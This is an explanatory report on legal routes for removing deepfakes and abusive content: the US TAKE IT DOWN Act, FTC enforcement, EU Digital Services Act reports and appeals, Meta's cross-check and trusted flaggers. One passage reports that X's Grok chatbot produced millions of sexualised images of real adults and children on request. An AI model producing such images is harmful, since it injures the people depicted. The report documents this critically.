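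Most platforms had some kind of reporting form ready in time. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked 16 apps and websites between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found a way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting options were hard to find. Bluesky required an account and put the option under "Adult content", and Snapchat's app had no specific choice for deepfakes. Indicator didn't test whether the companies removed anything.

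Victims still have to do most of the work of searching for the images, reporting each one, checking that it has gone and starting again when it reappears on another site. An actor can pay a monitoring firm to do this, but few teachers could afford one. Searching can make things worse, because a platform's software may treat the searches as interest in the image and show it to more people, according to Harlan and colleagues. Advertisements for paid removal services can also push the free forms down the search results. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed victims about reporting and concluded that the way platforms organise the process adds to the harm.

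### Objections and replies

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, warned when the bill passed that it had no safeguards against false complaints and was "highly susceptible to abuse". It also objected that people whose lawful material is taken down may have no recourse, because the Act protects platforms that remove content in good faith, and that the Act exempts services whose owners select most of the content themselves.

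Digital rights groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also opposed the removal procedure while Congress was debating it. They argued that 48 hours is too short to check a complaint, so platforms would delete content without checking or rely on crude filters. They also feared that private messaging services with end-to-end encryption, which can't see what their users send, might have to weaken the encryption to comply.

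Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the deadline, the fines and the protection for platforms create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She expects hostile users to target transgender people, sex workers and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump gave the critics an example in a 2025 speech to Congress when he said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too, if you don't mind," and added that nobody was treated worse online.

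The Act covers only intimate images, so it wouldn't let Trump remove an ordinary critical video. This limit also makes it harder to misuse than copyright law, because a reviewer can easily see that a news article contains no nudity but can't tell from the article who wrote it first. However, a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A malicious request against a sex worker's own photos looks the same as a genuine one, and the platform has strong reasons to grant it, so the risk of wrongful removal falls mainly on people who lawfully publish nude or sexual images.

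Supporters reply that victims were worse off without the bill, which senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced. Cruz, who later blocked the NO FAKES Act, often cited Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her and shared them on Snapchat. By Cruz's account, the images stayed online for most of a year and came down quickly after a senator stepped in. Most victims don't have that kind of help, and the sponsors wanted other families to get the same result without calling Congress.

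The time limit is also well justified, because online posts tend to reach peak attention within about 30 hours, according to research that Qiwei and colleagues cite. Even a platform that meets the deadline may act after most of the viewing has happened. Harlan and colleagues want platforms to remove an image as soon as the person shown complains, then restore it if a check shows the complaint was wrong. They also want a strong appeals process, which the Act doesn't require.

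Congress could narrow the disagreement without delaying removals by letting uploaders appeal while the image stays offline and penalising people who knowingly send false requests. Unlike copyright law, the appeals process would have to require platforms to keep the victim's name and address from the uploader. A penalty might frighten some genuine victims, as the threat of perjury frightens uploaders, so it would have to apply only to deliberate lies.

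### Enforcement so far

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for submitting them. A platform can owe up to $53,088 for each violation (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). If it ignored 100 valid requests and each counted as a violation, the maximum would be about $5.3 million, which could ruin a small site but would hardly matter to Meta or Google. In September, the FTC told victims to complain if a platform hadn't acted after 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

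The FTC says it has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudifiers, telling them that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The FTC's template for the letters states that they are not formal findings. The agency doesn't seem to have sued any platform under the Act so far. Advocates told Axios in May that strong enforcement would require taking companies to court (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026).

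Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) cites a review by the newsletter Court Watch of three successful federal prosecutions involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images. In each case the offender had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would work as well against a former boyfriend or classmate who targets one person, as happened to the teacher and the pupil. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigned for the law, is more optimistic and points to the first seizures of website domains under the Act.

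Pfefferkorn expects enforcement to depend on politics, with little risk for companies close to the administration, especially X. This is hard to check, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant or how long they take. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, she asks companies to add these numbers to their transparency reports. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a platform is ignoring victims, removing too much or doing both.

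### Grok and the wait for help

In late December 2025, X built image editing by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, into its main interface. Users could publicly ask Grok to alter photos of other people, with requests like the one in the title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of these images. Harlan and colleagues report an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced three million sexualised images of adults and children within days. "Sexualised" includes people in swimwear, so the number of nude images was lower.

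The people in the photos had few ways to respond. StopNCII could block copies of a picture that a victim had registered, but Grok could make a different one a minute later. A woman who had taken the original selfie could try a copyright notice. X's nudity form was the obvious choice, but it had led to no removals in the audit. The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act already applied, but it could lead only to a prosecution months later, not to quick removal.

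Musk at first joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", according to Techdirt. After news organisations reported that the bot was also undressing children, he said that people who used it this way would "suffer consequences". Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. X first restricted image generation on the site to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

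The public undressing of people in edited images on X went on for about three weeks, until pressure from the press and governments ended it. X could have blocked such edits from the first day, but a victim's report about one picture did not make it do so. Victims had no federal right to have the images removed until 19 May, four and a half months after the story broke.

Even if the Act had been in force, it would have helped only some of these victims. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so a picture of the teacher in a bikini would probably fall outside it, however humiliating. Victims would also have had to find and report their own images. If only one in a hundred of the three million images met the legal definition, they would still have had 30,000 to report.

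Police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, some of them after X reported them to NCMEC. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued one of its own users. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks before it released Grok's tools.

The larger gap concerns the tools that make the images. US federal law punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes of adults but not those who only create them, whereas creating them is a crime in Britain, South Korea and Australia. Nudifiers are also easy to get. The Tech Transparency Project found such apps by searching Apple's and Google's app stores, although both companies ban them, and Harlan and colleagues put their total downloads at 483 million.

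Minnesota has tried to ban nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to stop the law. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was so urgent. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, has no sympathy for nudifiers but thinks the ban covers too much other software and is probably unconstitutional, as he argued in an earlier Techdirt post. A narrower law could target services that undress identifiable people without their consent. It would also protect people who never learn that a fake of them exists and so can't request its removal.

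## Ordinary reports and appeals

A fake video of the teacher shouting a racist insult contains no nudity, and the teacher probably owns no copyright in it, so neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor a copyright notice will help. The teacher can still report the video to the platform. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives legal rights to people who report content, and it covers anything that EU or national law forbids. The DSA also protects people whose genuine videos a platform has wrongly removed. Anyone can use these rights, but when a group of lawyers used them against 301 posts they judged illegal, more than four in ten stayed online.

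### What the Digital Services Act gives everyone

Article 16 lets any person or organisation report illegal content through a form that must be "easy to access and user-friendly". The sender explains why the content is illegal, gives its location and states a good-faith belief that the notice is accurate. The platform must confirm receipt, decide promptly, tell the sender the result and how to contest it, and disclose any use of automation. The DSA sets no deadline in hours and leaves most definitions of illegal content to national law, so a fake that counts as a criminal insult in Germany may be lawful elsewhere. Once a clear notice has made a platform aware of illegal content, the platform can become liable for leaving it online.

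If the platform removes a post, Article 17 entitles the person who posted it to a statement of reasons. The statement must name the law or platform rule behind the decision, say whether software was involved and explain how to appeal. The same duty applies when a platform suspends an account, cuts its income or shows a post to fewer people.

Article 20 lets both sides complain to the platform for free for at least six months after its decision, so the teacher can challenge a decision to leave the fake online and the uploader can challenge its removal. The platform can't use software alone to decide these complaints. Either side can also go to court or, under Article 21, to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the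 decision.

Article 23 of the DSA deals with abuse. After a warning, platforms must temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and must stop processing reports from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. An honest mistake therefore carries no penalty, which should reassure victims who would be frightened by the threat of perjury in copyright law. The rule is weaker against a group that spreads false reports across hundreds of accounts.

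Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23. On a forum run by such a company, the teacher can send a notice but has no right under the DSA to file an internal complaint or seek an outside review.

### HateAid's test

HateAid, a German organisation that counsels people who face abuse online, tested these rights between April 2024 and July 2025. Its staff reported 301 items on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, some found by searching and others passed on by the counselling service. Lawyers reviewed every item, and HateAid included only those that were very likely illegal, such as incitement to hatred, banned symbols, insults and defamation. After platforms refused reports, HateAid filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to outside dispute bodies.

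According to HateAid's *Rights without reach*, the platforms removed 44% of the items after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Complaints succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Once HateAid had tried every remedy, 57% of the items were gone. By these figures, 184 complaints and dispute cases removed about 35 more items, or one for every five attempts.

| Platform | Removed after a simple report, 2024 | Removed after a simple report, 2025 | Successful complaints, 2024 | Successful complaints, 2025 |
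|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 29% | 40% | 33% | None |
| TikTok | 26% | 46% | 19% | None |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% | None | None |
| X | About 67% | About 67% | 18% | 21% |

HateAid has an interest in the result because it campaigns for stricter enforcement of the DSA and became a trusted flagger in June 2025. The US government has since imposed visa bans on HateAid's leaders, whom it accuses of censorship. HateAid describes its sample as unrepresentative. The simple reports are split across five platforms and two years, so each percentage is based on about 30 items on average, and YouTube's drop from 38% to 28% may amount to three posts. The overall fall in successful complaints is harder to attribute to chance. It coincided with a change in Meta's rules in January 2025 that allowed more political and religious insults. That change shouldn't have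 affected illegal posts, but HateAid found that Meta left up comments in 2025 that resembled ones it had removed the year before.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, agreed with HateAid's lawyers in every case it closed, which makes it less likely that they were too quick to call posts illegal. The teacher would probably do worse than HateAid in one respect, since few people can attach a legal assessment to a report. But most people would recognise a sexual deepfake as abuse more easily than a borderline insult, and HateAid's categories didn't include sexual deepfakes.

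X did far better in HateAid's test than in the nudity audit by Qiwei and colleagues. This may be because HateAid reported violations of law to a company that EU regulators can fine, while the audit relied on X's own policy. The two tests also covered very different content.

Some decisions came so fast that software probably made them. In 2024, TikTok decided 62% of the reports it processed, and 76% of complaints, in exactly 30 minutes. X handled 30% of reports in under ten minutes, though it says people oversee all of them. Neither platform told HateAid that it had used automation, and purely automated decisions on complaints would be illegal.

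Other reports got no decision. YouTube never announced a result for 48% of HateAid's reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025. It also had no internal complaint process for comments. In 2024, TikTok went at least three months without deciding on 71% of reported comments in "algospeak", which uses emojis or odd characters to get past filters. Without a decision, the sender has nothing to appeal. If the platform's receipt also has no reference number, the sender has little proof that the platform knew about the content.

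Users can complain about a platform to their national regulator, but this is slow. HateAid filed seven complaints, mostly with the German regulator, and in several cases waited six or seven months to hear that its complaint had gone to Ireland, where many platforms have their European headquarters. One complaint about Meta reached the European Commission, which added it to an investigation of how Facebook and Instagram handle reports.

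### Choosing the wrong category

Platforms run two reporting systems, one for illegal content and one for breaches of their own rules. Suppose the teacher opens the report menu under the fake video. The first options might include "bullying or harassment", which describes the problem well, while the option to report illegal content often comes last. If the teacher chooses "bullying or harassment", the platform treats the report as a complaint that the video breaks its rules.

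HateAid argues that the sender then loses the rights in Article 16, including confirmation of receipt, a prompt decision with information about remedies, and notice of any use of automation. X doesn't accept internal complaints about reports it rejects under its own rules, although HateAid reads the DSA as requiring it to. The teacher sees no warning about any of this on the screen.

Most people seem to take the weaker route. *Between Click and Consequence*, a 2025 study by Das NETTZ, a German organisation that works against online hate, showed posts that courts had classed as criminal to 2,040 social media users, who then went through simulated reporting steps from Meta's platforms, TikTok or X. Only 9% used the legal route in the Meta version, 2% in TikTok's and 11% in X's. X did best, probably because it asks people to choose between the two systems at the start.

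In the simulation, 27% of those who took the legal route gave up before the end, compared with 4% of those who reported a breach of the rules. Das NETTZ's totals imply that only about 150 people took the legal route, so about 40 gave up, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The share who give up in real use may well be higher, because the simulation left out the requirements to give a real name and sign a declaration, which had put off some interviewees.

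The forms for reporting illegal content are long and can be intimidating. HateAid counted five clicks to report a threat on Facebook as a breach of the rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. YouTube required people to swear under penalty of perjury that they were authorised to report, though the DSA lets anyone report illegal content. TikTok limited the explanation to 400 characters. Some forms advised people to get help from a lawyer.

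The weaker route, reporting a post for breaking the platform's rules, sometimes works better. Das NETTZ cites a test by the Spanish fact-checking group Maldita, in which Meta removed 17% of the Facebook posts reported for breaking its rules but only 6.8% of those reported as illegal. The test covered 58 posts, so the difference was about six. Someone in the teacher's position would do best to send both kinds of report, the rules report because the platform may act on it and the illegal-content report to preserve the right to appeal.

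### Meta's commitments of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission accepted promises from Meta and made them legally binding, which spared the company a possible fine. The Commission had opened proceedings in April 2024 and said in October 2025 that Meta appeared to be breaking the rules on reporting and complaints. Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

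Users in the EU should be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 it used to take. The form will fill in the address of the post and the name of a signed-in user. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that people will choose from common categories such as fraud or illegal goods instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta will also separate the two kinds of report more clearly and stop urging people to see a lawyer first. People who contest a decision will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

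These changes address most of the obstacles that das NETTZ and HateAid described, at least at Meta. Whether they help the teacher depends partly on the categories, because someone looking for "fake video of me" may not find it under fraud or illegal goods. Simpler forms also don't change what Meta does with a report. The people who reported the items in HateAid's 2025 sample all knew how to complete the form, and Facebook still left up 59% of the items after a simple report.

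The same limit applies to people whom Meta has wrongly banned. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, asks whether a text box and an attachment will be enough when Meta also seems to use automation for complaints. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will read the evidence and to accept deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the reporting rules, and that it could open new proceedings.

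### Cross-check and wrongful removal

Platforms make many mistakes when they remove content. In the DSA's first two years, users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. As with Content ID disputes, this share isn't an error rate. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta estimates that about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were wrong in the first half of 2026.

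Ordinary users normally learn of a mistake after their post has been removed, but some prominent users have had protection before removal. Under cross-check, which Meta started in 2013, if Meta's systems flag a post from a listed account, it stays up while additional staff and, in rare cases, company leaders review it. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* gives the number of listed users and organisations as about 660,000 in October 2021. They included politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and large publishers, as well as valuable advertisers, whom Meta listed partly "to protect revenue". Until September 2020, most employees could add a name to the list.

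The Wall Street Journal revealed the scale of Facebook's cross-check programme in 2021. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the Journal's account of a 2019 internal review, which called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and said that listed people could break the rules "without any consequences". Meta then asked for an opinion from the Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions independently.

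The board published its opinion in December 2022. It accepted that Meta needed some way to catch errors, because even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day at the volume Meta then handled. But it concluded that Meta had built cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Reviewers considered context and exceptions when judging listed users' posts, which they seldom did for ordinary users. Meta couldn't show that the extra review made decisions more accurate, and journalists and civil society groups had no clear way to get on the lists.

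Meta took more than five days on average to decide on listed users' posts. If a listed politician had posted a deepfake of a rival, most of the audience could have seen it before the review ended. The board recommended that Meta hide the most harmful posts during review, publish the criteria for its lists and let people who meet them apply to join.

Meta has a reasonable argument for some extra review. Governments and organised groups file mass reports to silence dissidents, and a mistake on a page with ten million followers affects more readers than one on the teacher's page. Neither point justifies including advertisers on the list or keeping the list secret. According to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*, Meta accepted many of the board's 32 recommendations but refused those that would have revealed who was in the programme. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency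 Report* records that a related list, which exempted some content from enforcement altogether, shrank by more than half.

Cross-check still exists in a broader form. Alongside the lists, Meta uses software that can select any user's post for a second review, based on the sensitivity of the topic, the expected reach and the likelihood of a mistake. According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the team behind cross-check asked the Oversight Board in March 2025 how to cover more people, and Meta afterwards invested more in a system in which several reviewers vote on a case. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* describes the work on the board's opinion as ongoing. Meta doesn't seem to have published a fuller update or a current figure for the lists. Selecting posts by risk is fairer than selecting people by status, but using expected reach as a criterion still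 favours accounts with large audiences.

### Outside dispute bodies

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and judged about half of them eligible. It started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

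| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

When the reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. They overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave reported content online. These figures suggest that a rejected complaint is often worth pursuing, though they aren't error rates.

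A default decision helps much less because it contains no reasoning about the post that might persuade the platform to reverse its decision. Users appealing account suspensions are affected most. More than 5,000 eligible requests concerned a banned account, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of them. In those cases, the centre ruled for the user about a third of the time. The centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

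User Rights has better data on compliance. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but about 13% of Meta cases. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and under 7% of Meta cases. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so all of them have a stake in the system's success. That gives them little reason to publish a figure as poor as Meta's unless it is true.

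HateAid was more successful with User Rights, where 73% of the content it complained about eventually came down. Instagram and TikTok followed every decision that User Rights made for HateAid in 2024. The figures from Eder and colleagues are from 2025, and Meta may have become less cooperative by then, or it may respond better to cases that lawyers have prepared.

The choice of dispute body matters as much as the choice of report category. Appeals Centre Europe judges only whether a platform followed its own rules, and it excludes impersonation and illegal content, so it would probably turn the teacher away. User Rights handles illegal content on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. HateAid couldn't establish which body could run an effective case about illegal content on X or YouTube. It tried ADROIT in Malta, which accepts cases about any platform but decided none of the 11 it received,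 and the Austrian regulator RTR, which decided one of 14. RTR has since reported that a complicated sign-up process with platforms held up about 44% of its admissible cases.

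## Trusted flaggers under the EU Digital Services Act

If a platform rejects the teacher's report, the teacher can ask a trusted flagger to report the fake video too. Platforms in the European Union must review notices from these approved organisations first. By 6 November 2026, national regulators had approved 90 of them in 22 of the 27 member states, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). But trusted flaggers don't have to take the teacher's case, and the chance of finding a suitable one depends on the country and what the fake shows.

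### How an organisation gets the status

Under Article 22 of the DSA, an organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where it has its seat. Individuals can't hold the status. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, considers applications from NGOs, trade associations, trade unions, fact-checkers, private companies and some public bodies, according to its publication *Trusted flaggers*.

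The coordinator checks that the applicant has particular expertise in detecting, identifying and reporting illegal content, is independent of every online platform, and prepares its notices diligently, accurately and objectively. The media regulator for French-speaking Belgium, CSA (2026), quoted these criteria in one of its decisions.

Regulators ask applicants for many documents to show that they meet these short criteria. In its *Trusted flaggers list of supporting documents for application*, the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT asks how applicants identify illegal content, what software they use and how they correct mistakes. It also requests an external audit of their finances, if they have one, and details of any ties to the state or to politicians. In Austria, KommAustria asked a family organisation, Familienbund Oberösterreich, how many people would work on notices and requested their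 CVs. It later refused the application.

The independence criterion requires independence only from platforms. According to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, REspect!, a German office that takes reports of online abuse, belongs to a centre funded by a federal ministry and two state ministries. This funding doesn't breach Article 22, but an office that relies on ministries for its income might hesitate to report posts that suit the government. Belgium's question about political ties at least lets the regulator see such links.

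Waiting times vary widely. REspect! applied on 6 June 2024 and had its approval by 1 October. BVOH, an association of online retailers, applied to the Bundesnetzagentur on 26 June 2024 and waited until June 2025.

Most applications for trusted flagger status in Germany have ended without approval. The German government told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that 27 applications had come in, of which two were pending and 21 had been refused, withdrawn or left incomplete. That leaves four approvals, which matches the four German organisations on the European Commission's list. The government did not break down the 21, so the figures don't show how many applicants the regulator judged unfit and how many gave up.

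### What the status changes

An approved organisation can send priority notices to any platform that Article 22 covers, wherever in the EU the platform has its headquarters. The platform must decide on them without undue delay, again with no fixed deadline. Priority applies only within the organisation's approved area of expertise, so an anti-piracy group can't use it for the teacher's video. *Public consultation on draft guidelines on trusted whistleblowers*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that only medium-sized and larger platforms must give priority to these notices.

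The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* says that trusted flaggers' notices get priority because they should be more accurate than an average user's, but that the platform alone decides whether to remove a post. If it does, the uploader has the same right to an explanation and an appeal as after any other notice.

Trusted flaggers must publish a report at least once a year that breaks down their notices by platform and type of illegal content and states what the platforms did about them. The French child-protection group e-Enfance published its first report for 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act's Trusted Flaggers* describes the reporting duty as part of a shift from flaggers chosen by platforms to flaggers chosen by national authorities.

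Under Article 22, a platform that receives a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or badly supported notices from a trusted flagger must send the evidence to the coordinator that approved the flagger. If the coordinator opens an investigation, it suspends the flagger's status until the investigation ends. After hearing the flagger's side, the coordinator can revoke the status if the flagger no longer meets the criteria. In Ireland the status also expires after three years.

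This penalty is milder than the damages in US copyright law but easier to trigger, because a coordinator can act against a trusted flagger whose notices are honest but careless.

### What seven flaggers reported

Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed staff from seven trusted flaggers in autumn 2025, when the public list had 46. They then held an online workshop with people from five of the seven, because several interviewees had asked to meet other flaggers.

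The researchers emailed each organisation once, and 15% of those on the list gave an interview. Organisations with complaints may have been more willing to talk, and no platform or regulator gave its account. But no new topics came up after the fifth interview, so the problems are probably common among organisations of this kind.

Approval as a trusted flagger took some organisations several months. One spent more than 200 hours on it over six or seven months, equal to about five weeks of full-time work. None of the seven organisations received extra money for the role. In most of them, staff write notices alongside their other duties, and one gives the work to whoever has time. An interviewee knew of groups that hadn't applied because there was no financial compensation.

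For each notice, staff also save the evidence, fill in the form, log the platform's confirmation, check later whether the post has gone and record all of it for the annual report. If the platform asks for more information, they repeat some of these steps.

Platforms make it harder for trusted flaggers to report content. Meta accepted 20 links per notice, so a flagger with 600 links would need 30 notices. Another platform sent a link to a form that stayed open for one hour and accepted at most ten addresses. One required a personal phone number to create an account for an organisation. Some platforms asked for the same information again and then stopped replying.

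One trusted flagger reported posts as illegal, and the platform replied that they didn't break its terms of service. A teacher who chose the wrong category in the report menu might get the same reply. Trusted flagger status didn't prevent the mistake, but a flagger with legal staff can recognise it and complain to the Digital Services Coordinator, as this one did.

Addictions France, a French charity that reports unlawful alcohol and gambling adverts, had similar trouble. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes difficulty getting a dedicated reporting channel and dealing with "stories", posts that soon disappear. In *Signaleur de confiance* (2026), a press release about its first year as a trusted flagger, the charity called the status promising but still imperfect.

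Flaggers' experiences differed by type of content. One interviewee who dealt with intellectual property reported a very high success rate and thought such cases were more clear-cut than political ones. Sekwenz and colleagues conclude from what flaggers told them that trusted flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often, but they didn't measure removal times. Workshop participants couldn't agree on whether to measure removal time from when they send a notice or from when the platform confirms it, which may happen late or never.

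Public data don't settle the matter either. Platforms must send statements of reasons for their moderation decisions to an EU database, which records whether a trusted flagger prompted each decision. One interviewee's organisation had sent dozens of reports, but the interviewee found perhaps fewer than ten of them in the database. This is likely because platforms often record such removals as enforcement of their own rules, which hides the flagger's role.

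### The platforms' own schemes

Platforms gave priority to reports from selected organisations before the DSA and still do. A study the Commission published in May 2026 found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 run by platforms, 12 by civil society groups and four by government organisations (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Google's YouTube Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme are open to organisations with expertise in any policy area. Snapchat and the French video game site JeuxVideo.com also have their own schemes.

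| | Article 22 | A platform's own scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the flaggers | A national regulator, using three legal criteria | The platform, often by reputation |
| What they report | Illegal content in their approved area | Whatever the platform agrees to, including breaches of its own rules |
| Where the status counts | On every platform above the size limit | On that platform |
| Why the platform gives priority | The law requires it | The platform finds it useful |
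| Who can end the status | The regulator | The platform |

The older arrangements had some advantages. One interviewee told Sekwenz and colleagues that Meta used to react to the reports their organisation emailed, whereas posts reported through the new form came down "bit by bit". Staff at another organisation found platforms' own policies useful where EU law had gaps, for instance on defamatory comments. If the teacher's country doesn't treat the fake as illegal, a partner in a platform's own scheme could still report it as a breach of the platform's rules, but an Article 22 notice would not be appropriate.

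The weakness of voluntary flagger schemes is that each platform chooses its own critics and can drop them. The DSA only partly corrects this because it allows these schemes to continue. An organisation that a regulator has rejected may therefore still have a fast reporting channel to YouTube or Facebook, and there is no official public list of such partners.

### Which harms have a flagger

Approvals began slowly. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission's list contained two trusted flaggers in July 2024, five months after the DSA came fully into force. The list lagged behind approvals, since its current version shows six organisations approved before the end of that month. It had 71 organisations from 21 countries at the end of March 2026 and has gained 19 since.

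The table counts the 71 trusted flaggers by the areas of expertise that the Commission lists for them. An organisation may cover several areas, so it may be counted in more than one row.

| Area of expertise | Organisations | Cover nothing else | Countries with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 25 | 2 | 14 |
| Cyber violence of any kind | 25 | 1 | 15 |
| Intellectual property | 23 | 11 | 11 |
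| Protection of minors | 23 | 6 | 17 |
| Cyber violence against women | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The categories are a rough guide. Addictions France appears under "risk for public security", and Austro-Mechana, which manages music copyrights in Austria, appears only under "illegal products". A Hungarian hotline has no stated area. Ten of the 25 organisations under fraud also cover intellectual property, including an Italian federation against music piracy. For these ten, "fraud" may more often mean fake goods or pirate subscriptions than a deepfaked actor recommending an investment.

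The pupil has the best chance of finding a flagger, since organisations that protect minors exist in 17 countries and many run helplines. The actor can turn to consumer groups or financial supervisors about scam adverts. The film studio has specialist bodies in 11 countries, which often handle only copyright.

Only eight of the 71 trusted flaggers list cyber violence against women. They are from Germany, Greece, France, Austria, Romania, Belgium and Italy. That looks low, since nearly all the people recorded in counts of public deepfake sites are women, but another 17 organisations cover cyber violence in general and might take a case of a sexual deepfake. In June 2026 Ireland approved its Internet Hotline for reports that include intimate images shared without consent, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM names three more as 'trusted flaggers'*. One of the other two approvals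 that month went to a music rights organisation.

The teacher's racist-insult video is harder to categorise. It could count as cyber violence or illegal speech, but a flagger must first decide that it is illegal, and its staff may know only their own country's law. Trusted flagger status is valid across the EU, so a Greek or Belgian organisation could in principle report a video about a teacher in Spain, which had no trusted flagger in March. But the interviewees in the Sekwenz study kept strictly to their approved areas, and several had no capacity for individual requests. One said that the status "is a very precious thing" but that nobody had explained it well to the public.

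The number of organisations doesn't show how many notices each one sends. A firm that scans platforms for pirated films with its own software can probably send more in a day than a women's helpline sends in a month.

### One notice in a thousand

Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, get only about 0.1% of their notices from trusted flaggers.

When trusted flaggers submit only a small share of notices, giving them priority delays the rest very little. If a platform receives a million notices, 1,000 of them from trusted flaggers, and each takes a minute to review, putting those 1,000 first adds less than 17 hours of work ahead of the others. A team of 100 reviewers would finish that in ten minutes.

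Most victims probably don't benefit from the trusted flagger scheme. Even if trusted flaggers sent ten times as many notices, 99% would still come from other people, so the quality of the ordinary report form matters far more to the average user.

But the percentage is a poor measure of what the flaggers achieve. A notice that lists 20 criminal posts with evidence counts the same as one that a user files out of dislike for a football club. Flaggers also spend some of their time getting wrongly removed accounts restored, which the figure leaves out. And 0.1% of a very large number can still be many posts, so the low share doesn't settle critics' concerns about wrongful removals. That would require knowing how many of the flaggers' notices were wrong, which is hard to tell from the available reports.

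### Expertise, power or symbolism

Legal scholars were debating trusted flagging before the DSA took effect. Naomi Appelman and Paddy Leerssen's *On "Trusted" Flaggers* (2022), which Sekwenz and colleagues summarise, sets out three competing accounts. The first is that flaggers bring expertise and give more groups a say in moderation. The second is that platforms and states share power with unaccountable organisations. The third is that the arrangement signals inclusion while platforms keep control.

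The evidence that trusted flaggers are expert is good where the law is clear and the organisation has legal staff. Copyright groups report high success, and outside reviews of HateAid's cases supported its lawyers' judgement. Small charities also know their subject, but platforms' responses often make no use of that knowledge. The claim that the scheme is inclusive is weaker, because it depends on who can afford to apply. Article 22 offers the same status to every organisation that meets the criteria, but a film industry body can pay for 200 hours of paperwork from its members' fees, while a volunteer group for migrants or disabled people may not be able to complete it.

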